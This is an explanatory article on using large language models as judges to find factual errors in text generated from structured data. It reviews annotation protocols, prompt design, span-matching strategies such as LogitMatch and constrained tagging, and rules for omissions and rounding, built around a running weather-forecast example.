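# Using a large language model to find factual errors in text generated from data

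## The task: checking generated text against its data

Data-to-text generation is the automatic writing of prose from structured input such as a table, a JSON record (nested fields and values stored as plain text) or a set of facts. It is used to write weather forecasts, match reports, product descriptions and summaries of patient data for clinicians. The prose is of little use unless it agrees with the data, and researchers increasingly use a large language model (LLM) to check whether it does. The model receives the data, the text and instructions, and lists the statements that the data do not support, usually with a reason for each. Researchers call a model in this role a judge.

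Developers traditionally built data-to-text systems from hand-written rules and templates. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023) point out in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* that an inaccurate sentence from such a system means a bug in the code or a mistake in the source data. Neural systems removed much of the manual work, but they can produce inaccurate sentences even when the code and data are correct. This is because a language model generates text by predicting a likely continuation of the words so far, which may be false.

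In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) asked three open models (Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr) to describe records freshly downloaded from the web. They instructed the models to use only facts derivable from the data. Nearly all the outputs were grammatical and in the right style, but crowdworkers marked at least one error in 76% to 86% of the texts, depending on the model. Some errors occurred because the data was incomplete. For example, when a record gave a wind speed without a unit, a model would guess the unit. The models also tended to pad descriptions of short, simple records with extra information.

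Newer generators make fewer errors, but they still make some. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on records from the same collection. It averaged 0.12 errors per description of a person, company or other entity, 0.76 per weather forecast and 1.05 per phone description. An LLM judge counted these errors, so the counts are only as reliable as the judge. According to Thomson and colleagues, an industry panel at a conference on language generation stressed that even rare errors can make users lose trust in a system and abandon it.

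### A running example

Take a small weather record that covers two days.

| Day | High | Rain | Wind | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10.71 °C | 1.06 mm | 6.24 m/s | no value |
| Tuesday | 8.20 °C | none | no value | 1012 hPa |

A system turns the data into this text: "Monday will reach about 11°C with some rain. Tuesday will be warmer and dry, with flooding easing in the city."

The text reads well but contains two errors. Tuesday's high is about two and a half degrees below Monday's, so "warmer" contradicts the data. The second error is the mention of flooding, because the record has no field for floods or river levels. There may well be a flood, but nobody can tell from the data, so annotators call such a statement not checkable.

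Two other differences between text and record are harmless. "About 11°C" is a fair rounding of 10.71 °C, and the annotation guidelines in *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) explicitly accept that kind of rounding. The text also leaves out the wind and the pressure. Omissions are unavoidable with larger records because, as Thomson and colleagues observe, a 300-word text cannot convey a thousand data points. They treat whether the writer picked the most useful ones as a question of content selection, not accuracy. A good judge would therefore return two entries for this text, while an overzealous one might return five by also flagging the rounded temperature, the missing wind and the missing pressure.

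### Why a human-written reference cannot settle accuracy

For a long time, the standard way to score generated text was to compare it with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same input. The best-known metric of this kind, BLEU, measures how much wording the two share. Suppose a forecaster had written, for the record above, "Monday will reach about 11°C with some rain. Tuesday will be cooler and dry." The generated text differs from this by only one word in about fourteen before it mentions flooding. Counting shared words doesn't show that this one word reverses the forecast. Conversely, an accurate sentence giving Monday's wind speed and Tuesday's pressure would match almost nothing in the reference.

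Thomson and colleagues make the general objection that reference-based metrics check the similarity of surface forms, which is different from checking meaning. They have seen no evidence that BLEU or related metrics predict accuracy. They think newer metrics such as BERTScore and BLEURT may help with short texts but share the basic limitation, because a basketball game can be reported correctly in many ways and there is no fixed set of facts that a report must include.

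The references are also not fully reliable. Thomson and colleagues had annotators check 40 human-written basketball reports from RotoWire, a corpus that researchers use to train and test generators. The annotators found 63 errors, or 1.58 per report, which surprised the researchers. One writer had transposed the digits of a player's 34 minutes on court, giving 43, and others had apparently copied a value from the neighbouring row or column. The annotators also found an average of 3.25 statements per report that they could not check, probably because the writers had first-hand information about the games and drew on their history.

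Mahapatra and Garain (2024), in *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models*, call the mismatch between a record and its reference "source-reference divergence". In one of their examples, from a restaurant dataset, the reference calls the place reasonably priced although the record gives no price. A reference-based metric would reward a generator for inventing the same detail. They also found that this divergence typically makes models trained on such pairs less factually consistent.

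Reference-free evaluation compares the generated text directly with its input data, without a human-written reference. This removes the cost of collecting references and lets researchers evaluate outputs for records that nobody has described. It also helps with contamination, the risk that a published test set was in a model's training data.

Checking generated text against its data requires deciding what counts as true, and researchers disagree about this. Thomson and colleagues ask whether a statement holds in the real world. For example, a record might mark a game as a home game for the Memphis Grizzlies without naming the venue. A report that places the game in Memphis goes beyond the data but will nearly always be right, and they do not want to penalise inferences that make a summary worth reading. Annotators who know the sport also find real-world accuracy easier to check, since they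 can consult their usual sources. And it may be almost impossible to say what the input data were for a system that pulls in outside databases or web pages.

Kasner and Dušek, by contrast, count as an error any information that the input does not support. This standard suits an LLM judge, which has the record in its prompt and usually cannot look anything up. The resulting error count can include true statements. In the running example, the claim about flooding counts as an error even if the river really is going down.

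### Checking before LLM judges

The most dependable way to find such errors has been to pay people to look for them. In 2020 Craig Thomson and Ehud Reiter of the University of Aberdeen published a protocol for doing this with computer-generated basketball reports of about 300 words. In the version that Thomson and colleagues later described, three annotators check each report against the game's statistics. They highlight each span of text that contains an error, assign it to one of six categories, and add a correction or comment. A curator then compares their highlights and keeps the errors that a majority found.

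The curator's job is hard because one mistake can have several valid descriptions. Thomson and colleagues discuss the sentence "Lou Williams scored 30 points and had six rebounds", where the figures belong to another player, Solomon Hill. One annotator may mark the name as wrong and another may mark both numbers. Annotators are told to prefer the solution with the fewest marks, but they cannot easily check every alternative. Any method that compares highlighted words has this problem, whether the annotators are humans or machines.

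The protocol worked well. Thomson and colleagues had four people recheck every listed error that the original three annotators had not agreed on exactly, and estimated that 98% of the list was valid. Each annotator alone found 82% to 87% of the verified errors, and any two together found more than 95%. The three neural systems that generated the 90 reports averaged 24.3, 18.8 and 16.8 errors per report.

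This annotation costs about $30 per report, and the annotators need to know basketball and pass a qualifying exercise. In 2021, Thomson and Reiter therefore organised a shared task, an open competition to find the same errors more cheaply. Teams received 60 annotated reports with the underlying game data, and the organisers tested the teams' systems on 30 more reports. The systems had to give the location and type of each error. The organisers scored them on recall, the share of the errors marked by annotators that a system found, and on precision, the share of the errors reported by a system that annotators had also marked.

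Four teams entered. The best fully automatic system came from Zdeněk Kasner, Simon Mille and Ondřej Dušek. It used rules to turn the game data into sentences that were certain to be true, selected the ones most similar to the sentence being checked, and passed both to a model the team had trained to spot wrong words. It reached a recall of 0.691 and a precision of 0.756. A hybrid system by Nicolas Garneau and Luc Lamontagne, in which software suggested possible errors and a person made the decisions, did better, with a recall of 0.841 and a precision of 0.879. Without the person, its scores fell to 0.503 and 0.334.

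Recall was much lower on hard errors than on easy ones, which the average does not show. The best automatic system had recall of 0.75 or slightly more on wrong names and wrong numbers, but 0.514 on wrong words. It found none of the statements that were misleading in context and none of those that annotators had marked as not checkable. Thomson and colleagues looked at the 84 mistakes, out of 622, that all three automatic entries had missed, and only 27 were simple slips in a name or a statistic. Another 26 involved a comparison between two teams, and 14 involved the phrase "only other", as in a claim that someone was the only other player to reach double figures. Checking that claim means going through the whole team and working out whom the report has already mentioned. Both errors in the weather example are hard ones, since checking "warmer" requires comparing two values and nothing in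 the record corresponds to the flooding.

Another automatic checker, a widely used metric called relation generation, uses a trained model to extract facts from a text and then looks them up in the data. It gave precision scores above 0.87 to two systems whose reports averaged 18.8 and 16.8 errors. Thomson and colleagues attributed part of this discrepancy to the metric being designed to predict facts rather than detect errors. Its extraction model was trained only on facts present in the input data, and not on invented ones.

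Other checkers use entailment models, which estimate whether one passage follows from another. The usual weakness of these models, according to Mahapatra and Garain, is that they work on single sentences, while factual consistency can depend on a whole document. SummaC-Conv, one of the metrics they use, partly addresses this by splitting the generated text and the comparison text into sentences, scoring every pair, and combining the scores into one number. They also use a simpler metric that compares the names of people, places and organisations. Neither would be much help with the weather text. The name comparison would miss the errors because they involve no names, and an editor could not tell from a single consistency score, even a well-calibrated one, that the problem is the word "warmer". In data-to-text work, the comparison text is also often the human-written reference, so the problems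 described in the previous section apply here too.

Trained models that mark individual words or spans do show where an error is. Kasner and colleagues list examples for translation, summarisation and propaganda detection as well as for data-to-text. But someone has to annotate training examples for the relevant domain and error categories. At $30 a report, annotating the shared task's 60 training texts would cost about $1,800, and they cover only basketball. An LLM judge takes its error categories and guidelines from the prompt, so a researcher who moves from basketball to weather can rewrite the instructions instead of commissioning a new training set. Most of the evidence on the quality of the resulting annotations comes from three studies.

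### Three studies of LLM judges

Kasner and Dušek first built Quintd, a tool that downloads new records from public sources, and used it to assemble a test collection, Quintd-1, between November 2023 and January 2024. The collection spans five domains: five-day weather forecasts, phone specifications, ice hockey games, health statistics over time, and facts about entities from the knowledge base Wikidata. Each domain has 100 records for development and 100 for testing, all without reference texts. The three open models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 each described the 500 test records, producing 2,000 outputs.

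GPT-4 and 100 crowdworkers from the platform Prolific then marked the errors in these outputs, with each crowdworker taking 20. Their instructions were similar, but the crowdworkers looked at charts and tables that the researchers had prepared for each domain, whereas GPT-4 received the raw data. GPT-4 also had to give a reason for every error. The researchers did not ask this of the crowdworkers because it would have made the work notably more complex. Workers needed English as a primary language and a perfect approval rate over at least ten earlier tasks, which is a fairly low bar for reading dense weather data. Only 100 of the outputs had a second human annotator. Kasner and Dušek kept GPT-4 out of the group of generators, a useful precaution because LLMs tend to favour their own outputs.

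Kasner and colleagues put more effort into human annotation. Of 230 crowdworkers who took a qualification task, 50 matched the researchers' own annotations closely enough to pass, and 45 of those accepted the main job. They annotated 1,200 new outputs about weather, phones and football, and a second qualified worker also annotated 475 of these. To check quality, the researchers included seven texts they had already annotated in each worker's batch of 32. They also annotated another 84 texts, which they used to try out prompts.

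Six models acted as judges. Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking are reasoning models, which generate intermediate reasoning before the answer. The same study also tests these judges on translation errors and propaganda techniques, where the source material and categories are different. Two large models and two small ones generated the texts, and the researchers accepted mistakes in them because the judges needed errors to find. The large generators were Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, so both judged some of their own writing, which the 2024 study had avoided.

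Song and colleagues wanted to train small generators for domains with no human-written examples, and they needed judges to measure whether the training had worked. They used the Quintd-1 test records, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the main judge and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as an independent second. To check whether the judges were reliable, they selected 60 records, 12 from each domain, and collected the outputs of four systems for each record. Three researchers involved in the work annotated the resulting 240 texts because they considered the task too complex for crowdworkers.

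Those annotators were experienced in data-to-text research and probably read the records more carefully than most paid workers would, but they were also checking a tool that their own results depended on. Song and colleagues used GPT-5.1's annotations to pick the records, aiming for three per error category in each domain so that rare kinds of error would be represented. The sample therefore has a higher share of unusual errors than ordinary output would, and errors that GPT-5.1 missed were less likely to be included.

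## The prompt, the answer format and the link back to the text

Kasner and Dušek wrote the prompt that the later studies build on. Song and colleagues reused it almost word for word in 2026, and Kasner and colleagues kept its answer format but wrote longer guidelines. Such a prompt has to define what counts as an error and make the model answer in a form that a program can link to exact words in the text.

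### The 2024 prompt

The prompt begins with a system message, a short text that sets the model's role. It describes the model as an "expert data-to-text error annotation system" that understands structured data, handles units and numbers correctly, and answers in JSON. The request follows, with the data, an instruction to annotate all the errors, and the text to check. Rows of backticks mark where the data and the text start and end.

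The prompt then gives a numbered list of categories. The model must use 0 for a fact that contradicts the data, 1 for a fact that nobody can check against the data, 2 for a fact that is misleading in context, and 3 for any other problem, such as bad grammar, irrelevance or repetition. Kasner and Dušek took inspiration from Thomson and Reiter's basketball protocol, but they did not separate wrong names from wrong numbers. They wanted clear boundaries between categories, a simpler interface for the crowdworkers and better agreement among annotators.

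The prompt also contains one worked example. Its record holds two facts about Aditi Bhagwat, the occupation "television actor" and the birth date 18 January 1981. The accompanying text gives the birth year as 1991, contains the claim that Bhagwat "used to be a popular Indian television actor", and ends with a sentence explaining where the data comes from. The sample answer lists five errors.

| Quoted words | Category | Reason |
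|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 0, incorrect | The birth year in the data is 1981 |
| used to be | 2, misleading | Suggests that the actor is dead |
| popular | 1, not checkable | Nothing in the data about popularity |
| Indian | 1, not checkable | Nothing in the data about nationality |
| The data comes from a knowledge graph. | 3, other | Superfluous remark |

The example covers every category in two sentences, but it contains no accurate text and no harmless difference between text and data. That may encourage a model to mark too much. The crowdworkers in the same study saw a different example, about a Nokia phone, because Kasner and Dušek had revised the example to be more instructive but could not afford to run GPT-4 again with the new version.

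The example also shows the model how much text to quote. It marks only the wrong birth year, "1991", not the whole phrase about the birth date. Kasner and colleagues later asked for the longest continuous span instead, meaning the whole fact. A judge following the 2024 example would mark "warmer" in the weather text, while one following the 2025 guidelines might mark "Tuesday will be warmer". For repetitive or badly written passages, Song and colleagues told the judge to report the fault once and quote at most ten words of it. They also asked for reasons of only a few words. Judges that agree about an error can therefore highlight different amounts of text, depending on their instructions.

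The prompt ends with a note to ignore omissions and reasonable rounding, and to return an empty list if the text has no errors. For the weather text from the running example, a good judge would return this:

```json
{
  "errors": [
    {
      "reason": "Tuesday's high (8.20 °C) is below Monday's (10.71 °C)",
      "text": "warmer",
      "type": 0
    },
    {
      "reason": "The data contain nothing about flooding",
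      "text": "flooding easing in the city",
      "type": 1
    }
  ]
}
```

The prompt requires the model to list errors in the order they appear in the text. This order later helps a program find the quoted words.

### Settings and data preparation

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The temperature setting controls how often it picks a less likely one. Kasner and Dušek set the temperature to 0 so that GPT-4 would always pick the most likely token and other researchers would be more likely to get the same annotations. Kasner and colleagues did the same for the open models they ran themselves, but not for the proprietary ones, which generally do not offer the setting.

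Kasner and Dušek also used an option in OpenAI's interface that forces the answer to be valid JSON. This prevents the model from adding text that a program isn't written to handle, as models tend to do. Llama 2, for instance, often confirmed the request before writing its description, even when the researchers had told it to output only the text. The JSON option probably also made up for a mistake in the prompt, where the sample answer, as printed, is not valid JSON because it lacks braces and several field names lack quotation marks.

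Kasner and colleagues went further and fixed the structure of the answer, so that every entry had to contain a reason, a quotation and a category number. Some reasoning models did not support this, so for those the researchers removed the intermediate reasoning from the output and used the last complete JSON object in what remained. All these measures control only the form of the answer, so an entry can be valid JSON and still quote words that do not occur in the text.

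The data needs preparation too. Kasner and Dušek made three changes to their records after watching what went wrong in early trials of the generators:

- They added units wherever a value was ambiguous without one, as with wind speeds.
- They removed identifiers, timestamps, file names and other metadata, which the models otherwise tended to mention.
- They thinned out the weather data and the health time series, because some records ran to more than 10,000 or 20,000 tokens. The target was about 8,000.

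The prompt did not explain field names such as "homeTeam", since models can interpret these without help. Only the health time series came with a title and a description.

These changes were meant to improve the generated texts, but they also matter for judging. If the record gives a wind speed of 6.24 without a unit, a judge cannot check whether "6.24 km/h" is right. The judge also needs the same version of the record as the generator. Otherwise, it will report a value as not checkable when the generator copied it correctly from a field that was later removed.

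### Why the reason comes first

In each entry of the answer, the reason comes before the quotation and the category because each token a language model writes depends on the ones before it. When the model in the example above chooses the word "warmer" and the category 0, it has already stated the two temperatures and which one is lower. If the reason came last, it could only justify a choice already made. Kasner and Dušek reported that asking for a reason seemed to make the annotations more precise at almost no extra cost, but they based this on what they called "cursory observations".

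Kasner and colleagues later tested a prompt that did not ask for a reason. Agreement with their own annotations, measured by F1, rose from 0.20 to 0.22 for Llama 3.3 and fell from 0.25 to 0.24 for DeepSeek-R1. These differences are too small to mean much. The test also does not show whether the order of the reason and the quotation matters, because none of the prompts asked for the reason after the quotation.

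One kind of mistake suggests why reasons may help less than expected. GPT-4o sometimes wrote in its reason that a passage was correct, then marked it as an error anyway. In one case, it wrote that a description of a game's duration "aligns with the data". By the time the model writes this, it has already started an entry in a list of errors. The required format continues with a quotation and a category, and has no field for withdrawing the entry. A yes-or-no field after the reason would let a program discard such entries, but none of the three studies tried adding one.

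Reasons still help the people who use the annotations. Someone who sees "flooding easing in the city" highlighted may wonder what is wrong with it, and can find out from a short note saying that the record has no flood data.

### Which instructions make a difference

Kasner and colleagues compared five prompts on the 84 texts they had annotated themselves. The base prompt has six categories, because the researchers split incoherent and repetitive text off from "other". It briefly illustrates each category and then lists hints, which largely repeat the guidelines for the human annotators. For example, the judge should mark only what it is sure about and ignore subjective descriptions such as "a lightweight smartphone". Another hint, to skip any fact one is thinking of checking with Google or ChatGPT, makes sense only for a person.

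Each of the other four prompts changes one thing. One adds an instruction to think step by step before answering, one adds five annotated examples, one removes the illustrations and hints, and one removes the request for reasons. The table shows the F1 score, which requires the judge to mark the same characters and choose the same category as the researchers, and the average number of errors the judge marked per text.

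| Prompt | Llama 3.3: F1 | Llama 3.3: errors per text | DeepSeek-R1: F1 | DeepSeek-R1: errors per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.20 | 2.4 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 1.1 |
| Five examples | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.21 | 1.4 |
| No guidelines | 0.11 | 3.4 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| No reasons | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.24 | 1.1 |

All of these scores are low, partly because the task is hard for people too. When the seven researchers who annotated the texts all marked the same 12, their average agreement was only 0.44. Each of the 84 texts had just one annotator, so a difference of a few hundredths between two prompts could easily be chance. The two cases where Llama's score fell by about half are more convincing.

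Removing the guidelines was one of them. Llama then marked an extra error per text, and its score dropped from 0.20 to 0.11, so most of the additional marks were probably false alarms. DeepSeek-R1 changed in the same direction, but less. This fits the content of the hints, most of which are about what the judge should not mark. The test does not show whether the hints or the illustrations mattered more, since the researchers removed both at once.

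Llama did even worse when asked to reason step by step before answering, marking only a third as many errors as before. Such reasoning often helps with arithmetic and logic, which checking "warmer" against two temperatures seems to involve. But Kasner and colleagues found that Llama tended to "overthink": it would identify a real error, produce an argument defending the text, and then leave the error unmarked. With the weather text, such a model might identify that Tuesday's high is lower, then reason that "warmer" could refer to the night or to how the air feels without rain, and leave the word unmarked. The hint to mark only errors it was sure of probably made this worse, because almost any error looks less certain after a search for possible excuses.

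DeepSeek-R1's score, by contrast, barely moved, which is unsurprising for a model that already reasons before answering. The version tested was based on Llama 3.3 and was the same size, but instructing Llama to think step by step did not give it the same ability. The difference therefore probably comes from DeepSeek's additional training in reasoning.

The five examples raised Llama's score to 0.25 and lowered DeepSeek-R1's to 0.21. DeepSeek's developers had already warned that examples in the prompt make the model perform worse. Kasner and colleagues advise against examples and recommend detailed guidelines instead. They suspect that the examples distract the model because each one is long and complicated. Kasner and Dušek had a related problem with their generators. A full example with its data did not reliably fit into the prompt, and when they included only a sample text, the models copied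 people and things from it into their own descriptions.

The advice on guidelines has better support than the advice on examples, because examples helped only one of the two models. Both models are about two years old, so a developer using a newer judge would do well to repeat the comparison on a few dozen annotated texts.

### Finding the quoted words

To highlight an error or compare a judge's marks with a person's, a program needs the start and end positions of the quoted words in the text. Kasner and Dušek found these positions by string matching, searching the text for exactly the same sequence of characters.

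The program searches for the quotations in the order the judge listed them, starting each search where the last match ended. If it finds nothing in the rest of the text, it searches the whole text from the beginning, in case the judge listed the errors out of order.

The moving starting point helps with repeated phrases. In one of the study's weather forecasts, for the German town of Niemegk, the phrase "3-hour precipitation of 0.31mm" appears for 6 January and again for 7 January. If the judge flags the temperature on 7 January and then the precipitation on the same day, the program is already past the first mention of precipitation when it looks for the second error, so it marks the correct one. But if the judge flags only the precipitation on 7 January, the program searches from the beginning of the text and marks the wrong day.

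GPT-4 returned 6,927 errors for the 2,000 texts, and the program failed to find the quotation in 137 cases, or 2%. Kasner and Dušek checked these by hand and found that in most of them GPT-4 had either not copied the words exactly or had quoted something it flagged as missing from the text. Losing the entries about missing words did no harm, since the prompt excludes omissions. The 2% does not include quotations matched to the wrong occurrence, because the program counts those as found.

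### Tagging, indexing and matching

Quoting the words is only one way for a model to point at them. In preliminary tests, Kasner and Dušek also tried asking for the positions of the first and last characters, and asking for a copy of the text with the errors marked in it. Quoting worked best, but they did not publish a detailed comparison. Two years later, Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, compared the three approaches systematically. They call them matching, indexing and tagging. For the word "warmer" in the weather text, the answers would look roughly like this:

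| Strategy | Answer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging | A copy of the whole text that contains `<error type="incorrect">warmer</error>` | Copying the text exactly |
| Indexing | `[61:67] = incorrect` | Counting characters |
| Matching | `{"text": "warmer", "label": "incorrect"}` | Telling repeated phrases apart |

Tagging avoids the problem of repeated phrases, because each tag sits right next to the words it marks. But the model also has to copy the rest of the text, and language models tend to change text as they copy it. According to Semin and colleagues, they correct typing errors and capital letters, and sometimes even factually wrong sentences. When copying the weather forecast, a model might replace an incorrect "warmer" with "cooler", and the error would disappear from the copy. Matching has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since the model copies only the quoted words.

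With indexing, the model gives the position of an error instead of copying the text, so it has to know, for example, that "warmer" begins after 61 characters. A language model processes tokens and learns only indirectly how many characters each one contains, so the positions it gives are informed guesses. In one test, a model marked characters 247 to 261 of a Czech translation, which began in the middle of one word and ended in the middle of another. Researchers can help by putting each word's position in front of it, but this makes the text harder to read and may interfere with the model's understanding of it.

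The strategies also differ in cost, because users of commercial models pay for each token. Semin and colleagues estimate the length of an answer from the length of the text in characters (*n*), the number of marked spans (*m*) and their average length (*l*):

- tagging: *n* + 28*m*
- indexing: 17*m*
- matching: 13 + *m*(29 + *l*)

The constants are the numbers of characters in the tags, brackets and field names. In the 2025 data-to-text study, a text had 715 characters on average, and the crowdworkers marked about 2.5 spans of 50 characters each. For such a text, the formulas give 785 characters for tagging, 43 for indexing and 211 for matching. These figures exclude the reasons because the formats compared had no field for them.

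Semin and colleagues tested the strategies with four open models and GPT-5-mini on four tasks. In the first three, the models had to find names of people, places and organisations in 13 languages, grammatical errors in essays by learners of English, and errors in machine translations. In the fourth, an artificial task, they had to find a pattern in a random sequence of about 100 words, but only where a certain other word was or was not next to it. This produces many identical phrases, only some of which are correct answers.

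The table gives the F1 scores for Qwen3-8B, the smallest of the open models. As in the prompt comparison, a predicted error counts as correct only if both its position and its category are right.

| Strategy | Names | Grammar | Translation | Repeated patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Indexing | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Indexing with numbered words | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
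| Matching | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Matching with occurrence number | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.70 |

Plain indexing did badly with every model. Numbering the words helped larger models much more than Qwen3-8B. Llama 3.3, for example, improved from 0.28 to 0.70 on names. Tagging gave the most consistent results and was clearly the best on grammar, where an essay contains 14 errors on average, many of them tiny.

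To handle repeated phrases, the model can add a number to each quotation to show which occurrence is quoted, such as 2 for the second (last row of the table). The model still has to count, but only a few phrases rather than hundreds of characters. On the artificial task, this raised Llama 3.3's score from 0.49 to 0.87. It made little difference on names and translations, where most of the spans were unique. A weather forecast that describes each day in the same words, like the one for Niemegk, lies somewhere between these cases, so adding an occurrence number would be a simple precaution.

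The translation task is the most similar to checking text against data, because the model has to compare a text with a source and decide what is wrong. Every version of tagging and matching scored between about 0.09 and 0.14 on it, with every open model tested. The main difficulty was deciding what counts as an error, and how the model marked its location hardly affected the result.

The comparison also showed a drawback of forced JSON, which fixes the structure of the output from the first token and so prevents models from writing out reasoning before the answer. Without this constraint, models sometimes did so unprompted, and this could improve the answer. The effect was not uniform, and it does not arise with reasoning models, because the constraint does not apply to their intermediate reasoning.

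Matching is still common. *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026), a study of translation errors, includes a baseline prompt that requires the exact erroneous words from the translation and forbids character positions.

### LogitMatch

If the model copies a quotation wrongly, a program cannot find it in the text. LogitMatch, which Semin and colleagues developed for the matching strategy, prevents these copying errors. Before a language model picks its next token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. LogitMatch then rules out all the tokens that would make the quotation differ from the text. It does not require any training.

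The method switches between three modes:

1. In default mode, LogitMatch leaves the model's choice of tokens alone. This covers the brackets, the field names and fields such as a reason. The category is an exception, because the researchers limited it to the valid labels.
2. When the model opens the field for the quoted words, LogitMatch changes to select mode. The model may now pick any token that occurs in the text, and this becomes the first token of the quotation.
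3. In copy mode, the model has two options: the token that comes next in the text, or a quotation mark that ends the quotation. It stays in this mode until it picks the quotation mark, and then returns to default mode.

For the second error in the weather text, the model could start with "flooding" but not with "floods", which the text does not contain. After "flooding" it could stop or continue with "easing". It could not write "flooding receding", even if it gave that phrase a higher probability.

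The same word can consist of different tokens. "Hello" may be a single token in the input, but the model may write it as "Hel" followed by "lo". Copy mode therefore accepts any token that matches the beginning of the remaining text. Quotation marks need similar care, because some tokens combine a quotation mark with the first letters of a word or with the comma that follows.

LogitMatch removes failed matches by design, and this helped most on the learner essays. The essays have spaces around punctuation marks, and models tend to delete these spaces when copying. Qwen3-8B improved from 0.12 to 0.17 and Mistral Small from 0.16 to 0.23, but tagging still scored higher, at 0.27 and 0.31 respectively. Semin and colleagues also report an improvement for names, but in their detailed figures Gemma 4 gained slightly and the other three open models scored slightly lower than with ordinary matching.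 On translation errors, Qwen3-8B scored 0.11 with and without the method.

The method cannot tell which occurrence of a repeated phrase is meant, so it also needs the occurrence number. It requires access to the logits, so the researchers could not use it with GPT-5-mini, and it does not work with any judge reached through an interface that returns only text.

None of the four test tasks was data-to-text, so the benefit for a judge of weather forecasts or match reports is unknown. The 2024 results suggest it would be small for a strong model. Only 2% of GPT-4's quotations could not be located in the text, and some of those referred to text that was missing, so no method could have located them. The benefit would be larger for a small model checking messy text.

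### Constraining the copy of the whole text

Semin and colleagues also tried to apply the same constraint to tagging but gave up because of difficulties with tokens at the edges of the tags. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (Štulc and Drchal, 2026) solved this problem. The model copies the text, and at each step it can only continue the copy exactly or write part of a valid tag. The program tracks how far the copy has got, so it knows the position of every tag, even when a phrase appears more than once. A tag can also start or end inside a word, which is useful for translations, where 22% of the error spans do so, often at a wrong grammatical ending.

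The researchers tested the method on six datasets, including the names, essays and translations from the earlier comparison, but again none contained data-to-text output. Of 255,312 answers, 56 (0.022%) failed, all because a reasoning model ran out of space or never finished its reasoning. When the researchers removed the constraint and kept the same prompts, 34.6% of the answers did not reproduce the text correctly. They also tested matching spans by having the model quote a few words of context around each one, which lost 8.5% of them. That is four times the rate of lost quotations in the 2024 study, though the models and tasks were different.

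Exact positions did not always lead to better annotations. With Gemma 4, constrained tagging scored 0.51 on the learner essays, compared with 0.42 for LogitMatch and 0.53 for the ordinary tagging of Semin and colleagues. When a copy was inaccurate, their program searched for the tagged words near the expected place instead of rejecting the whole answer. On translation errors, all three methods scored between 0.13 and 0.14. Quoting with context was more accurate than constrained tagging on four of the six datasets.

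Štulc and Drchal trace the remaining mistakes to the choice of spans. A model that copies the whole text has to decide at each word that might be an error whether to open a tag, and it opens too many. Constrained tagging missed fewer of the correct spans than the other methods on every dataset, but it also marked more text that it should have left unmarked. The researchers therefore recommend it for suggesting spans that a person then accepts or rejects. The models also often gave correctly placed spans the wrong category. In the translations, they classified 72% of the minor errors as major.

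## Omissions, rounding and other differences that are not errors

A generated text rarely contains everything in its record. In tests by Song and colleagues, the weather records averaged 3,294 tokens, and a small model without extra training described them in about 126, or 4% of the length. One caption in their paper describes COVID-19 vaccination in Thailand from February 2021 to September 2022 by giving only the first and last values of the series, which is reasonable for a caption.

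Without instructions about omissions, an LLM judge may treat them as errors, because every field the text leaves out is a difference between the text and the data. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 flagged some omissions even though the prompt excluded them.

Omissions also do not fit the answer format, because there are no words to highlight. To report that the weather text from the running example leaves out the pressure, a judge has to quote a phrase about something else or make one up. Kasner and colleagues therefore consider span annotation a poor method for finding omissions and recommend combining it with other methods.

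### Tolerance instructions in the three studies

All three studies used a few lines of the prompt to make the judge more tolerant. Kasner and Dušek told GPT-4 "do not count omissions as errors" and "do not be too strict", and gave rounded values and abbreviated text as examples of acceptable differences. Kasner and colleagues wrote rules for particular cases instead. Song and colleagues kept the 2024 notes and added new ones, including one that tells the judge to accept a different spelling, transliteration or use of accents if the name clearly refers to the same entity, as with "Dvořák" and "Dvorak".

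| Difference | Kasner and Dušek, 2024 | Kasner and colleagues, 2025 | Song and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted information | Not an error | No instruction | Not an error |
| Rounded numbers | Accept | Accept in weather forecasts | Accept |
| Abbreviated text | Accept | No instruction | Accept |
| Subjective remarks | No instruction | Ignore | No instruction |
| Doubtful cases | No instruction | Skip | No instruction |
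| Spelling variants in names | No instruction | No instruction | Accept |
| Repetition | Counts as "other" | Has its own category | Counts once per passage |

The 2025 prompt has no rule on omissions, but it counts a statement that "leaves out important information" as misleading. A judge could therefore report some omissions as misleading, and such a report may be correct. In the example that Kasner and Dušek gave their crowdworkers, a phone comes in black, blue and grey, and the text says it is available in black. They marked this as misleading because a reader would assume that black is the only colour. Leaving out the colours altogether would have been harmless.

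The studies also differ on subjective remarks. The worked example from 2024, which Song and colleagues reused, marks "popular" as not checkable. A judge following the 2025 rule might treat the same word as an opinion and not mark it, so error counts from the two prompts are not directly comparable, even for the same texts.

Kasner and Dušek told their crowdworkers to leave doubtful cases unmarked but did not include this instruction in GPT-4's prompt. That may be one reason GPT-4 marked more errors than the crowdworkers.

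The rule on repetition can change the results a lot when a generator keeps repeating itself. One of the small models that Song and colleagues trained wrote weather forecasts averaging 767 tokens, six times as long as before training, and GPT-5.1 counted 16.66 errors per forecast. If a text like this repeats one clumsy sentence twenty times, a judge without the rule could count twenty extra errors. The rule covers "repeated or stylistically poor information" but does not settle whether a wrong temperature that appears twice is one error or two.

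### A rule for rounding

None of these prompts defines how much rounding is reasonable. A simple rule can illustrate what a definition would involve, although none of the studies used one. Let *x* be the value in the record, *r* the number in the text, and *u* the unit to which the text rounds. The number is acceptable if

|*r* − *x*| ≤ *u*/2

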